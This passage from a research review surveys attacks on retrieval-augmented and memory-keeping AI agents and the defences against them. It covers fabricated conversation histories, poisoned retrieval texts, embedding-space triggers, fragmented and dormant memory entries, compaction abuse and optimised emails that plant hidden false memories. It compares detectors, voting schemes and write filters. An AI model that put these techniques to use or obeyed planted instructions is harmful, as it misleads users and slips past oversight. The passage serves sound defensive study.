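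The experiments tested five styles of injection on three open models. The table shows the average share of cases in which the model produced the attacker's chosen output, first with short passages and then with long ones.

| Defence | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-70B | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% → 87% | 70% → 76% | 76% → 73% |
| Reminder not to follow instructions in the data | 90% → 85% | 43% → 81% | 71% → 71% |
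| Warning about malicious content | 86% → 87% | 51% → 80% | 65% → 59% |
| Markers around the data (Spotlight) | 74% → 62% | 57% → 58% | 61% → 52% |
| User's request repeated after the data (Sandwich) | 62% → 52% | 29% → 25% | 33% → 28% |
| Filtering by similarity between passages (RAGDefender) | 83% → 87% | 52% → 81% | 69% → 66% |
| Second run with the user's task hidden (MELON) | 46% → 21% | 14% → 11% | 16% → 12% |
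| Trained detector (INDIRECT-PIA) | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Relevance filter (MINE) | 0.5% → 1.6% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 0.5% → 0.7% |

Without a defence, longer text made little difference to how often the attacks worked, partly because they already worked so often. The reminder and the warning became much less effective on Llama-3.1-70B, which Phan and colleagues attribute to dilution by the longer text, but neither weakened on Qwen. Repeating the user's request after the document worked slightly better with longer text on all three models.

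A defence can keep the attack rate low but also reduce the number of useful answers. With long passages, Llama-3.1-70B answered 23% of questions correctly under MELON and 30% with no defence. The trained detector blocked every attack, but when injections were disguised as a natural change of subject, the model's accuracy was 4% with short passages and 20% with long ones.

MINE removes text that does not fit the user's question. It divides the document into short spans, represents each as a vector, and looks for a set of spans S with the highest score:

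score(S) = −½ ln(1 − sim(q, S)²) − 0.4 · Var(S)

The first term is higher when the set's average vector points in a similar direction to the question's vector q. The second penalises spans that are unlike the rest. An instruction to advertise shoes would score poorly on both terms in a passage about architecture. On Llama-3.1-70B, average accuracy under attack was 92% with short passages and 89% with long ones.

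The filter was weaker against an attacker who knew how it worked and planted two passages that matched the document's subject. On Llama-3.1-70B, that attack succeeded in 5% of short cases and 23% of long ones, while accuracy fell from 85% to 65%. Attack success against Sandwich also rose, from 16% to 40%. Length can therefore matter more against an attacker who adapts to the defence than the averages for fixed attacks suggest.

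### Fabricated conversation history

One of the five injection styles was a fabricated history, in which the document contained text that imitated the boundaries between conversation turns. The model could then treat the user's question as already answered and the attacker's instruction as a new request from the user. The attacker could do this without access to the real conversation.

This form of context injection was far more effective than a plain instruction. On Llama-3.1-70B with no defence, the plain instruction succeeded in 37% of short cases and 38% of long ones, while the fabricated history succeeded in 97% of both. With the reminder, the fabricated history's success rate rose from 23% in short passages to 89% in long ones, one of the largest effects of length in the study. With Sandwich, it rose from 16% to 33%. On Qwen with the reminder, it rose only from 71% to 76%.

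Many-shot jailbreaking also uses fabricated history, but there the user supplies it. Wang and Sun used the same technique for a harmless purpose, inventing an exchange to make a model discount outdated values. In each case, text that looks like a past conversation guides what the model does next.

MINE kept the success rate of fabricated histories below 1% on Llama-3.1-70B because the attacker's new task was unrelated to the user's question. The protection depends on that mismatch. If the user asked to write to Maria, a relevance filter would be unlikely to remove a false exchange in which the user confirmed her new address, because the exchange would be highly relevant to the request.

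## Poisoned documents in a large retrieval collection

A retriever is also a relevance filter, and it can fail in the same way as MINE. An attacker who can predict the question can write a false passage that the retriever will rank highly. A large collection offers little protection, because the false passage competes only with passages relevant to the same question.

### Poison among millions of texts

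In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) planted false texts in three collections used to test question answering. Natural Questions (NQ) has 2,681,468 texts, HotpotQA has 5,233,329 and MS MARCO has 8,841,823. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers, had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, and inserted five texts per question supporting it. The retriever returned five texts for each question, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answer. PaLM 2 gave the invented answer to 97% of the questions on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS MARCO.

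The attacker in this test could add texts but could not read the collection or query the answering model, and knew nothing about the retriever. Giving the attacker the retriever's parameters in a second version made no consistent difference. The attacker had to know the question in advance, but not its exact wording. When a model rephrased each question before the search, the attack still succeeded in 87%, 93% and 79% of cases.

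To succeed, a poisoned text must be retrieved and then mislead the model. On NQ, texts designed only to match the question took every place in the retrieval results but produced the attacker's answer 3% of the time. Texts that only stated the falsehood took about half the places and produced the attacker's answer 69% of the time. The full attack used texts that did both, and they took 96% of the places.

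Collection size matters little because of how ranking works. Let s_k be the similarity score of the k-th best legitimate text for a question q. A single poisoned text p enters the results when:

sim(q, p) > s_k

Adding a million texts on other subjects leaves s_k, the score of the k-th best legitimate text, unchanged. Only new texts that closely match the question can raise it. To fill all five places, the poisoned texts must each score higher than s_1, the score of the best legitimate text, and on NQ they usually did.

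Zou and colleagues also tested the same questions on a collection of 21,015,324 Wikipedia passages, where the five poisoned texts for each question made up about one passage in four million. The attack succeeded on 95% of the questions from NQ, 100% from HotpotQA and 94% from MS MARCO.

Across 1,000 other questions on NQ, the poison appeared in the results for only 0.3% and changed none of the answers, so an owner who tested the system with ordinary questions would probably notice nothing. Removing duplicates did not help, because a language model had written each false text separately. A filter for unnatural prose could not catch most of the poison without also flagging many legitimate texts. Two RAG systems that assess retrieved text before relying on it still gave the attacker's answer to between 73% and 87% of targeted questions. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the poisoned texts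 being relevant to the question.

### When one poisoned text is enough

Zou and colleagues also fixed the number of poisoned texts among the five retrieved, to test whether such texts mislead the model separately from whether they are retrieved. The table shows how often the attack then succeeded.

| Poisoned texts among five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
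| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A single poisoned text worked about half the time, so an attacker can succeed without a majority of the retrieved texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which proposes a competing attack called CorruptRAG, argues that PoisonedRAG is effective only when poisoned texts outnumber those containing the correct answer. The table is consistent with this claim, because the four legitimate texts retrieved with a single poisoned one may all be about the right subject without giving the answer.

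Retrieving more texts reduces the share that are poisoned but does not remove them. When 50 texts were retrieved per question, the five poisoned texts made up about a tenth of the results, and the attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. Inserting more poisoned texts raised the success rate again. Retrieving more texts also increased the computation needed for each answer.

These experiments used models from 2023, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2. Researchers still use the attack as a standard test. For example, *PRA-RAG* (2026) proposes a defence and tests it against poisoned texts generated with the PoisonedRAG method, using models that include GPT-5-mini.

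### Triggers in an agent's memory

Some agents retrieve records of past tasks and imitate them. For example, a driving agent may look up similar situations and repeat what it did then. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) attacked such agents by planting records of harmful actions, such as a sudden stop. They intended the agent to retrieve these records only when the user's request contained a trigger, a short piece of text chosen by the attacker.

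Unlike PoisonedRAG, which makes the poison resemble the question, AgentPoison alters the question by adding a trigger. Chen and colleagues searched for a trigger that would move any request containing it into a small region of the embedding space, far from ordinary requests. The planted records contain the same trigger, so their vectors also lie in that region, where there are few or no legitimate records. Requests without the trigger land elsewhere and retrieve ordinary records. Adding records to the store would therefore not crowd out the poison unless some of them landed in the same region.

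The tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and an agent that works with health records. Planted entries made up less than 0.1% of each store, and performance on requests without the trigger fell by less than 1%. The abstract reports an average attack success rate of over 80%, but the introduction gives 82% for retrieval and 63% for the whole attack. The lower figure is the safer one for how often an agent did what the attacker wanted.

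The attacker needs considerable access. Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker can add entries to the store, perhaps because an outside company hosts it or because it draws on unverified sources. They also assume that the attacker has the embedding model's parameters, although their triggers also worked against other embedding models, including a closed one from OpenAI. The trigger must also appear in the user's request, which is hard to arrange if the attacker is not the user. Later attacks plant entries through ordinary use of the agent, so they need no direct access to the store.

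### Fragments and dormant entries

*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) assumes this weaker kind of attacker, who can reach memory only through user messages, tool outputs or messages from other agents. Its benchmark has 1,227 cases of three kinds. In the simplest kind, a single entry contains the falsehood, such as the false address for Maria. In the second, the attacker spreads the falsehood over several entries that look harmless alone. One might record that Maria has two addresses, another that she prefers the newer one, and a third what the newer one is. In the third kind, an entry lies dormant until a particular situation arises. An example is a rule to copy an outsider on the contract that Maria receives at the end of each month.

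The main tests used ten models and three memory store designs, with a retrieval budget of three. The table shows the average share of responses that matched the attacker's aim. Source weighting lowers the rank of entries from less trusted channels, such as tools and other agents. The consistency check rejects new entries that seem to overwrite or contradict trusted ones. The last column shows the results when both defenses are combined with a filter for unusual entries.

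| Kind of poison | Cases | No defence | Source weighting | Consistency check | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful entry | 353 | 45% | 44% | 5% | 4% |
| Fragments | 253 | 52% | 17% | 23% | 12% |
| Dormant entry | 621 | 77% | 72% | 28% | 14% |

Newer models were not reliably safer. GPT-5 had the highest overall rate without a defence, at 67%, and GPT-4o the lowest, at 55%. The absolute rates may be somewhat too high, because an automatic scorer compared the words in each response with the attacker's aim. In a check against human judgement, it labelled as poisoned 63 responses that two people had both considered ambiguous.

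Gao and colleagues then varied the retrieval budget with no defence in place. With a budget of zero, the agents failed most ordinary tasks because they lacked the necessary facts. As the budget increased from one entry, clean utility stayed stable but the attacks became more successful. Success rose most sharply for fragments, starting at a budget of about two.

A larger budget helps fragments meet because the whole set must fit into the results. Suppose three fragments rank first, third and sixth for a request. A single harmful entry in first place gets through with k = 1, but the complete set needs k = 6, because the lowest-ranked fragment decides. The same effect appears in probabilities. If each fragment independently has a chance p of being retrieved, then for m fragments:

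P(all retrieved) = p^m

If a larger retrieval budget doubles the chance that a single entry reaches the model, from 0.4 to 0.8, the chance that all three entries in a set reach it rises eightfold, from 0.064 to 0.512. This calculation assumes that entries are retrieved independently. Fragments about the same subject tend to be retrieved together, so the real increase could be smaller, but a set still gains more than a single entry does.

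Other results from the benchmark support this explanation. When defences screened new entries, 39% of fragment attacks got every fragment into the store but failed to get them all retrieved for the same request. When all the fragments were retrieved together, they pushed the response towards the attacker's aim in 84% of cases. Source weighting also worked far better against fragment attacks than against the other two kinds, presumably because pushing one fragment out of the results leaves the set incomplete.

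Fragments were also the most sensitive to a growing store. Gao and colleagues increased the history from 50 to 500 records in a test with GPT-5 and Mem0, which searched by embeddings and returned three entries.

| Records in the history | One harmful entry | Fragments | Dormant entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21% | 38% | 51% |
| 200 | 19% | 14% | 43% |
| 500 | 12% | 8% | 32% |

Adding records gave some protection here, whereas the millions of texts in the PoisonedRAG tests gave almost none. About a tenth of the added records came from the same domain as the attack, so some of them could compete with the poison for the three retrieval places. The poison also looked like ordinary text and was not engineered to outrank everything else for one question.

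Filters that screen entries before storage cannot take into account which entries will later appear together or what a future user will ask. For this reason, Gao and colleagues conclude that such filters have "structural blind spots" for fragments and dormant entries. That phrase is too strong, because the consistency check more than halved the success of both kinds.

It is harder to judge how often filtering blocks genuine updates. Clean utility stayed at about 94% with the consistency check and with the combined defence. But in the runs without poison, these filters admitted the background records unchecked, so the figure doesn't measure how often they would reject a genuine update, such as a real new address for Maria. In a separate test, a control that rejected every new entry cut the attack rate to 3.7%, but agents then completed only 2.2% of tasks that depended on a legitimate update.

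### Voting across separate passages

Another defence is to limit how much any one passage can influence the answer, on the assumption that some poison will be retrieved. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a version called RobustRAG, which divides the retrieved passages into groups of one or more and has the model answer from each group separately. A malicious passage can then corrupt only the response from its own group.

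The system still has to combine the responses, which may express the same answer in different words. One method extracts the keywords from each response and counts each keyword at most once per response. It then gives the model only the most frequent keywords and asks for a final answer. The other method combines, as the model writes the answer, the probabilities that the model assigns to each next token when reading each group separately. No probability can exceed 1, so a corrupted group has limited influence on the total.

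A simplified vote shows how this limits an attacker. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and gets a separate answer from each. Eight give the correct answer, one gives a wrong answer and one gives none. An attacker replaces two of the passages that supported the correct answer with passages that support the same wrong answer. The vote changes from 8–1 to 6–3, and the correct answer still wins.

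For another question, the vote might start at 5 to 3, with two passages giving no answer. The same attack can turn it into 3 to 5, and the wrong answer wins. Each replacement can take one vote from the correct answer and give one to its rival, so the lead shrinks by up to two. If v₁ is the number of votes for the correct answer, v₂ the number for its closest rival and k′ the number of passages the attacker can replace, the correct answer is certain to win when:

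v₁ − v₂ > 2k′

If an attacker replaces two passages, the lead must be greater than four votes. This holds whatever the malicious passages contain, provided that each can affect only one vote.

Certification is the process of proving such a guarantee for a particular question. Xiang and colleagues define it through a quality score M, which compares a response with a reference answer a. A system is τ-robust on a question if:

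M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that an attacker with k′ passages could cause

For a factual question, M is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Certified accuracy is then the share of questions on which no attack within the limit could make the answer wrong. The attacker may know the defence, the model and the question. The attacker may also put anything in the malicious passages and rank them anywhere.

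On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for ordinary RAG. Its certified accuracy was 38%. Another 33% of its answers were correct without an attack but could not be proved safe, though attacks would not necessarily succeed on them. The remaining 29% were wrong without an attack. In tests with actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG reduced their success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

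The guarantee holds only if the number of malicious passages is limited and useful legitimate passages outnumber them. Xiang and colleagues mostly tested one malicious passage among ten. They argue that this is realistic for web search, where an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results. The guarantee would fail against PoisonedRAG if all five inserted texts reached the top ten, because only five legitimate passages would remain and the correct answer could not have a majority. Chen and colleagues say that AgentPoison can fill all the retrieved places, which would leave no legitimate passages to outvote it. Voting therefore needs a separate safeguard, such as restrictions on who can add entries, to keep the number of malicious passages low.

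### Answers that need several passages

Separating passages also prevents the model from combining them. Suppose a user asks which city Maria's manager works in. The manager's name is in one passage, and the city where that person works is in another. A model that reads each passage alone cannot answer from either. Isolation should keep harmful fragments apart in the same way, but it provides no way to distinguish harmful combinations from useful ones.

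Larger groups help only a little. If the system divides ten passages into five pairs, at most one pair can contain both passages about Maria's manager, so the correct answer gets at most one vote. Malicious passages in two other pairs can outvote it. The keyword method might discard the answer even without an attack, because it appears in only one response. Larger groups also give the attacker more influence, because two malicious passages can affect two of five votes, compared with two of ten when the system processes each passage separately. The evaluation of RobustRAG used two sets of short questions and a biography-writing task, but not HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents.

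Running the model separately on each group also takes more computation. With ten groups of one passage each, the keyword method needs ten responses and an eleventh for the final answer, whereas ordinary RAG needs one.

*PRA-RAG* allows groups to overlap. By default, it retrieves eight texts, samples several subsets of three, and combines information from the subsets as vectors instead of counting votes. Any two texts appear together in six of the 56 possible subsets, so facts from different texts have some chance of being combined. But overlap also spreads the poison to more groups. The default test uses one poisoned text, which appears in 21 of the 56 subsets, or 38%, while in a vote over eight separate texts it would affect only one vote in eight. Two poisoned texts would appear in 36 of the 56 subsets, a majority.

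## How outside text becomes stored memory in OpenClaw and Hermes

Voting over retrieved passages works only if attackers can't add many of them, but a personal agent adds to its own memory while it reads text from outsiders. OpenClaw and Hermes are open-source personal agents that handle mail, files and web pages for a user and keep long-term memory about the user's life and work.

### Four routes into memory

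*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes four ways such agents write to long-term memory. The four ways differ in what starts the write and who chooses the content.

| Route | What starts it | Who chooses the content | Harmless example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | Whoever wrote the request | A user asks the agent to remember that she is vegetarian |
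| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads during a task | The model, applying the developer's policy | The agent reads that a weekly meeting has moved to another room and saves the change |
| Compaction | The context window fills or the session ends | The model that writes the summary, under the developer's prompt | The summary of a long trip-planning session keeps the flight dates |
| Task to procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task, recovers from an error or receives a correction | The agent, which judges that the steps are reusable | After preparing an expenses report, the agent saves the steps as a routine |

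Outside text can enter by any of these routes. A model can mistake a sentence on a web page for a request from the user, and standing policies about what to save are often vague. OpenClaw's prompt told the agent to save relevant or important information, and a false statement about the user's work can easily seem relevant and important. The paper also found that agents typically have no check between deciding to save something and writing it to memory.

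The fourth route exists in Hermes but not in the version of OpenClaw the paper tested. Hermes can revise its saved procedures and treats steps that ran without an error as validated. The paper warns that later revisions may therefore build on a malicious step and entrench it. Its experiments used only one follow-up session per case, so they don't show how often this happens.

### Compaction as a way in

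The limited size of the context window gives outside text another way into stored memory. By the time the window fills, it may contain the user's messages, a stranger's email, several web pages and some older memories. The system then has a model summarise all of this and writes the result to persistent memory. The model cannot reliably identify the source of each statement, and compaction prompts usually do not require it to separate trusted sources from untrusted ones. A claim from the stranger's email can become a plain statement in the summary, with no record of who made it.

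Repetition makes this more likely, because a summarising model tends to treat repeated claims as important. Outside text also uses space in the window, so its author can influence when compaction occurs. Du warns that summaries lose rare details first, so a safety rule the user stated once may disappear while a false claim repeated several times survives.

A larger context window would fill and trigger compaction less often, but outside text could still enter stored memory this way, because some systems also compact at the end of every session.

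### Results for each attack and agent

The paper tested these routes with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attacks in seven settings, including email, web browsing and running code. In each test, the agent first carried out a task that exposed it to the poisoned content. A separate language model then checked whether the memory store contained the attacker's instruction or an equivalent. Finally, the agent received a related request in a new session. Both agents used GPT-OSS-120B with their default configurations.

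MPBench's attack success rate measures only whether the agent stored the poison. Its retrieval success rate (RSR) is the share of stored cases in which the agent later acted on the poison, so an entry the agent retrieves but ignores counts as a failure. The "overall" columns give the product of the two rates.

| Attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: RSR | OpenClaw: overall | Hermes: stored | Hermes: RSR | Hermes: overall |
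|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct command to save something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| Command that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| Repeated claim, saved through compaction | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| Plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
| False record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
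| Malicious step in a saved procedure | n/a | n/a | n/a | 58% | 62% | 36% |
| Average | 34% | 17% | 5% | 67% | 65% | 43% |

Across both agents, attack success averages 50.46% and RSR averages 41.05%, but neither agent's own results are close to these averages. On average, attacks worked from start to finish about 5% of the time on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. Compaction was the most reliable way to get poison into Hermes, though the command that waited for the user's agreement did more damage overall.

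The paper attributes the difference to design. Hermes has a more permissive policy on what to save, and its memory compaction threshold is only 2,200 characters, or roughly 350 words. It places its persistent memory in the system prompt at the start of every session, so a poisoned entry reaches the model without a search. According to the paper, OpenClaw retrieved memory only when the agent called a search tool.

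From this, the paper concludes that agents that write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". The explanation is plausible, but comparing two agents on one model cannot show that the risk rises in proportion. The agents also differ in other ways, and the experiment didn't vary their write policies or retrieval methods separately. In several settings, including email and web browsing, the poison arrived in a block labelled as external data, not through the agent's own tools.

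### Why plausible facts escape detection

Many defences against prompt injection look for text that tells the agent what to do. A command to save something fits that description, but a false claim about Maria's new address may not. Recognising it as false requires information from outside the message, such as who really sent it.

The paper tested four detectors on MPBench. In the table, "obvious" attacks are the two kinds of command and the repeated claims, and "plausible" attacks are the false facts, false records and malicious procedures.

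| Detector | Obvious attacks caught | Plausible attacks caught | Harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 52% | 18% | 0.3% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 48% | 47% | 5% |
| DataFilter | 29% | 11% | 53% |
| CommandSans | 68% | 28% | 45% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 73% | 43% | 9% |
| PromptArmor | 84% | 43% | 1% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 74% | 42% | 3% |

Every detector caught fewer plausible attacks than obvious ones, and DataFilter flagged harmless text more often than it flagged either kind of attack. The paper calls the weakness structural because retraining did little for overall detection. That conclusion is too broad for PIGuard, whose detection of plausible attacks rose from 18% to 47% after retraining. Some of that gain may come from patterns shared by the benchmark's attacks, which one language model wrote from a set of templates. Attacks written in other ways may have fewer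 common patterns for a detector to learn.

### GhostWriter

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents GhostWriter, an attack that plants false memories through emails and calendar invitations. In one example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, much like the email about Maria. The attacker cannot access the agent or its memory store, but can reword the message so that it more closely resembles requests the user is likely to make.

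The experiments tested five memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) with four language models and simulated mail and calendar tools, but did not include OpenClaw or Hermes. Each system began with memories of a working week containing 32 events, so few other memories competed with the poisoned ones.

On average, the systems stored about 98% of the attacks. Most of them save every interaction in some form, and only Mem0 and ExpeL, which transform the content before saving it, sometimes failed to preserve the poison. The average activation rate, or how often the poison changed the agent's behaviour, was about 60%. Torres and colleagues describe measuring activation after retrieval, so the share of all attempts that worked may be lower.

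ExpeL had the lowest activation rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues suggest this is because ExpeL treats memories as examples of past tasks rather than as facts. An ordinary prompt injection still succeeded against it 92% of the time.

The emails also showed a gap in detection between commands and plausible facts. PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, detected 85% of the versions that gave orders but only 6% of those that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter detected no emails of either kind.

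### MemGhost

In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding test. Their attack, MemGhost, succeeds only if the agent saves a false memory, does not reveal it in its reply, and behaves differently in a later session as a result. The attacker sends one email and receives no feedback, so they trained a small language model beforehand to write such emails, rewarding it for success against a stand-in agent.

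They tested the attack on 56 new cases using complete agents and a working mail server. In the foreground tests, the user asked the agent to process the inbox and saw its reply. In the background tests, a scheduler started the task, as personal agents allow, and the agent contacted the user only if it found something to report. The Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code SDK, and the other models ran in OpenClaw. "Full success" requires all three outcomes.

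| Model | Background: stored | Background: full success | Foreground: stored | Foreground: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96% | 88% | 95% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 71% | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 80% | 93% | 71% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96% | 91% | 89% | 77% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96% | 75% | 96% | 43% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 95% | 79% | 98% | 21% |

By contrast, five handwritten attacks never fully succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. A model's resistance to simple attacks is therefore weak evidence that it would resist an email that an attacker has optimised.

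MiniMax-M2.5 stored nearly every false memory in the foreground tests, but its long replies usually revealed the attack. Zhang and colleagues also asked the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, this cut the attacks' full success rate from 75% to under 2%. The agent still stored 68% of the false memories, and 48% of the attacks changed its later behaviour, so the report helps only if the user reads it and removes the false memory.

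Other defences were less effective. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed 92% of the emails. Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to ignore instructions in outside data, still stored the false memory in 49% of cases. AgentDoG, which audits the full record of an agent's actions, missed 93% of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40% of those on the Claude agent.

These results also test the claim that agents with more aggressive memory are easier to poison. In the background setting with GPT-5.4, MemGhost fully succeeded in 87.5% of cases on OpenClaw and 82.1% on Hermes, a difference of only three cases out of 56. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each agent's memory files with Mem0, the rate was 85.7% on both. In the foreground setting, the attack succeeded less often on Hermes (52%) than on OpenClaw (75%), largely because Hermes's replies exposed more attacks.

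The large gap in MPBench therefore does not hold for a stronger attack on a different model. A cautious policy can keep out much ordinary poison, but it offers less protection when an email is designed to look worth saving. How stored poison returns to the context may also matter. Zhang and colleagues describe OpenClaw's main memory files as loaded into the context automatically, so poison in those files would get there without a search. In GhostWriter, systems that saved everything also saved nearly all the poison, which supports part of the original claim. However, no study here shows that exposure rises in proportion to how freely an agent writes to memory.

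MemGhost's rates apply only to emails that have already reached the inbox. The tests did not include spam filters or follow memories over weeks of use. The preprint also appears unfinished, with placeholder text in its limitations section.

### Screening writes and retrievals

AM-Sentry, the defence that Torres and colleagues propose, has two parts. A write policy decides whether to save each new entry, and an optional retrieval screen checks entries again before they enter the context window. Each of the three write policies can be used with or without the screen, giving six configurations.

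The first policy asks a language model only whether an entry will be useful. The second asks it to score the entry's utility, the reliability of the information, its type and its origin, each from 0 to 1. It then calculates:

usefulness = 0.6 · utility + 0.4 · reliability

vulnerability = type · (1 − origin)

The policy saves an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction scores 1 for type and an untrusted email scores 0.2 for origin, so the policy rejects an instruction in such an email because its vulnerability is 0.8. Contact details score only 0.1 for type, which gives Maria's false address a vulnerability of 0.08. If the model considers the address essential, the address has a usefulness of at least 0.6 even with a reliability score of zero, and the policy saves it. The formula can therefore miss false information that contains no instruction,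 much as a detector that looks for commands would.

Under the third policy, a model scores each entry on a seven-item checklist. One item is whether the entry could cause harm, for example by redirecting messages, and a low score on that item alone is enough to reject the entry. The other items include the entry's source, whether it contradicts existing memories and whether anyone could verify the claim. A second model then checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first.

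The retrieval screen discards entries that are irrelevant to the request, contradict trusted information, or contain instructions or unverifiable claims from an untrusted source. The table shows the results for GhostWriter emails that stated false facts or made polite requests.

| Write policy | Attacks stored, without the screen | Attacks that worked, with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness only | About 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, 80% with DeepSeek, nearly all with Gemini | Much lower, and similar to the scoring policy |
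| Four scores | 71% at best with GPT-5.4-mini, 70–84% with Gemini, little improvement with DeepSeek | Much lower, and similar to the usefulness policy |
| Checklist | 15% on average, but 77% with Llama | Below 12%, but 20% with Llama |

The two result columns measure different stages, so the drop from 15% to below 12% does not measure the screen's effect. Without a defence, the activation rate was about 60%. If the same rate applied to the 15% that passed the checklist, about 9% of attacks would work even without a screen. The screen's benefit is clearer with weaker policies and with Llama, which handled the checklist badly.

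The policies reduced ordinary performance only slightly in most tests. On A-Mem, the screen or the checklist lowered most models' scores for matching the correct answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a language model judged the answers instead, the scoring policy sometimes did better than no policy. Performance fell more with Llama, which rejected many legitimate entries, and ExpeL generally did worse as the policies became stricter.

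Those averages come from a simulated week that included some changed plans, such as extended deadlines, so they are limited evidence of how the defence handles rare but important updates. A strict checklist could reject a real change to Maria's address for the same reason as a false one, because both would redirect messages. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and did not test attackers who knew about the defence.

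### What the developers have changed

OpenClaw has since begun to track where memories come from. According to the *v2026.8.1* release notes, newly recorded content from network sessions stays labeled as untrusted and is kept out of the context that the agent loads automatically. The release also quarantines memory writes made after an agent has taken in network content. These controls address the failure that GhostWriter and MemGhost exploit, in which an outsider's claim becomes indistinguishable from the user's own information.

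The protection is incomplete because an explicit memory search can still return untrusted entries, and older files without tracking keep their existing status. A new command lets users delete memories from a particular session or participant, but the original transcript and older notes with no recorded origin may remain.

Hermes has added more scanning. Nous Research's May release notes, *NousResearch/hermes-agent v2026.5.28*, describe a scan of recalled memory as it loads, about 15 new threat patterns, and markers that separate tool results from the system's own text. Repo Explainer's *Hermes Agent*, a third-party guide, says Hermes also scans entries for suspicious patterns before saving them. These scans are unlikely to catch a false address stated plainly.

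OpenClaw has also expanded what its agents can recall. The August version lets personal agents draw on their other private conversations by default and automatically consolidates observations into long-term memory. In *v2026.9.2*, agents that have session tools and share a server can read one another's conversations by default, including those of other users. The release notes advise administrators to restrict this access and to put users who do not trust one another on separate servers.

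## Planted memories in commercial assistants

Commercial assistants such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot also keep memories between sessions, and some companies have tried to plant favourable memories about themselves. In February, Microsoft (2026) documented these attempts in *Manipulating AI memory for profit* and called the practice AI Recommendation Poisoning.

### Buttons that ask to be remembered

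Most major assistants accept links that open a conversation with a message already written. A website can put such a link behind a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's assistant with a request to summarise the page. In the cases Microsoft found, the message also contained an instruction to remember the company, for instance as a trusted source on its subject. The most aggressive messages included advertising copy for the assistant to store. Some companies sent the links by email.

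Microsoft's description is unclear about what happens after a click. In one passage, the message fills the assistant's input box, while in others it runs immediately. The difference matters because a user who has to press "send" can read the message first.

These links plant memories through explicit instructions to the assistant. The request arrives as the user's own message, so a safeguard that treats web pages and emails as untrusted may not apply to it.

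Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made tools, including website plugins and CiteMET, a code package for adding the buttons. Promoters present these tools as search engine optimisation for language models. In *Microsoft found an LLM attack in the wild*, de Wet (2026) reports that CiteMET's creator said "remember" was never intended to be coercive. All the companies Microsoft identified were real businesses, and one sold security products.

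### What the count measures

Microsoft's researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 distinct prompts (the report's summary gives "over 50") from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. They counted each prompt once, however many pages or emails contained it.

| Stage | Microsoft's evidence |
|---|---|
| A company creates a link that asks to be remembered | 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies |
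| A user clicks the link | No count |
| The assistant stores the memory | One demonstration with a fictional website |
| The memory changes a later recommendation | Hypothetical examples |
| The user suffers harm | Hypothetical examples |

In one hypothetical example, a finance chief clicks a button on a blog and weeks later commits millions to the cloud supplier the assistant recommends. Microsoft also suggests that an assistant told to trust a website might also trust strangers' comments on it. Both are plausible, but the review found no instance of either.

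The figures could understate how many companies use the technique, because a review of email would miss buttons that appear only on websites. Microsoft did not publish the total number of links it examined, so we can't tell from the figures how common the practice is among AI links. The figures also don't measure how often the attempts worked. Microsoft says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in Copilot.

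Microsoft published searches that organisations can use to find links to assistants containing words such as "remember", "trusted" or "future", and customers with its Safe Links service can check whether anyone clicked them. The searches would also flag a harmless request to summarise an article about the future of farming. Even a click on a link meant to plant a memory would not prove that the assistant stored anything, so someone would have to check its saved memories.

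At least one account has already blurred the distinction between prompts and companies. OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, puts the number of companies at over 50.

### From biased advice to stolen conversations

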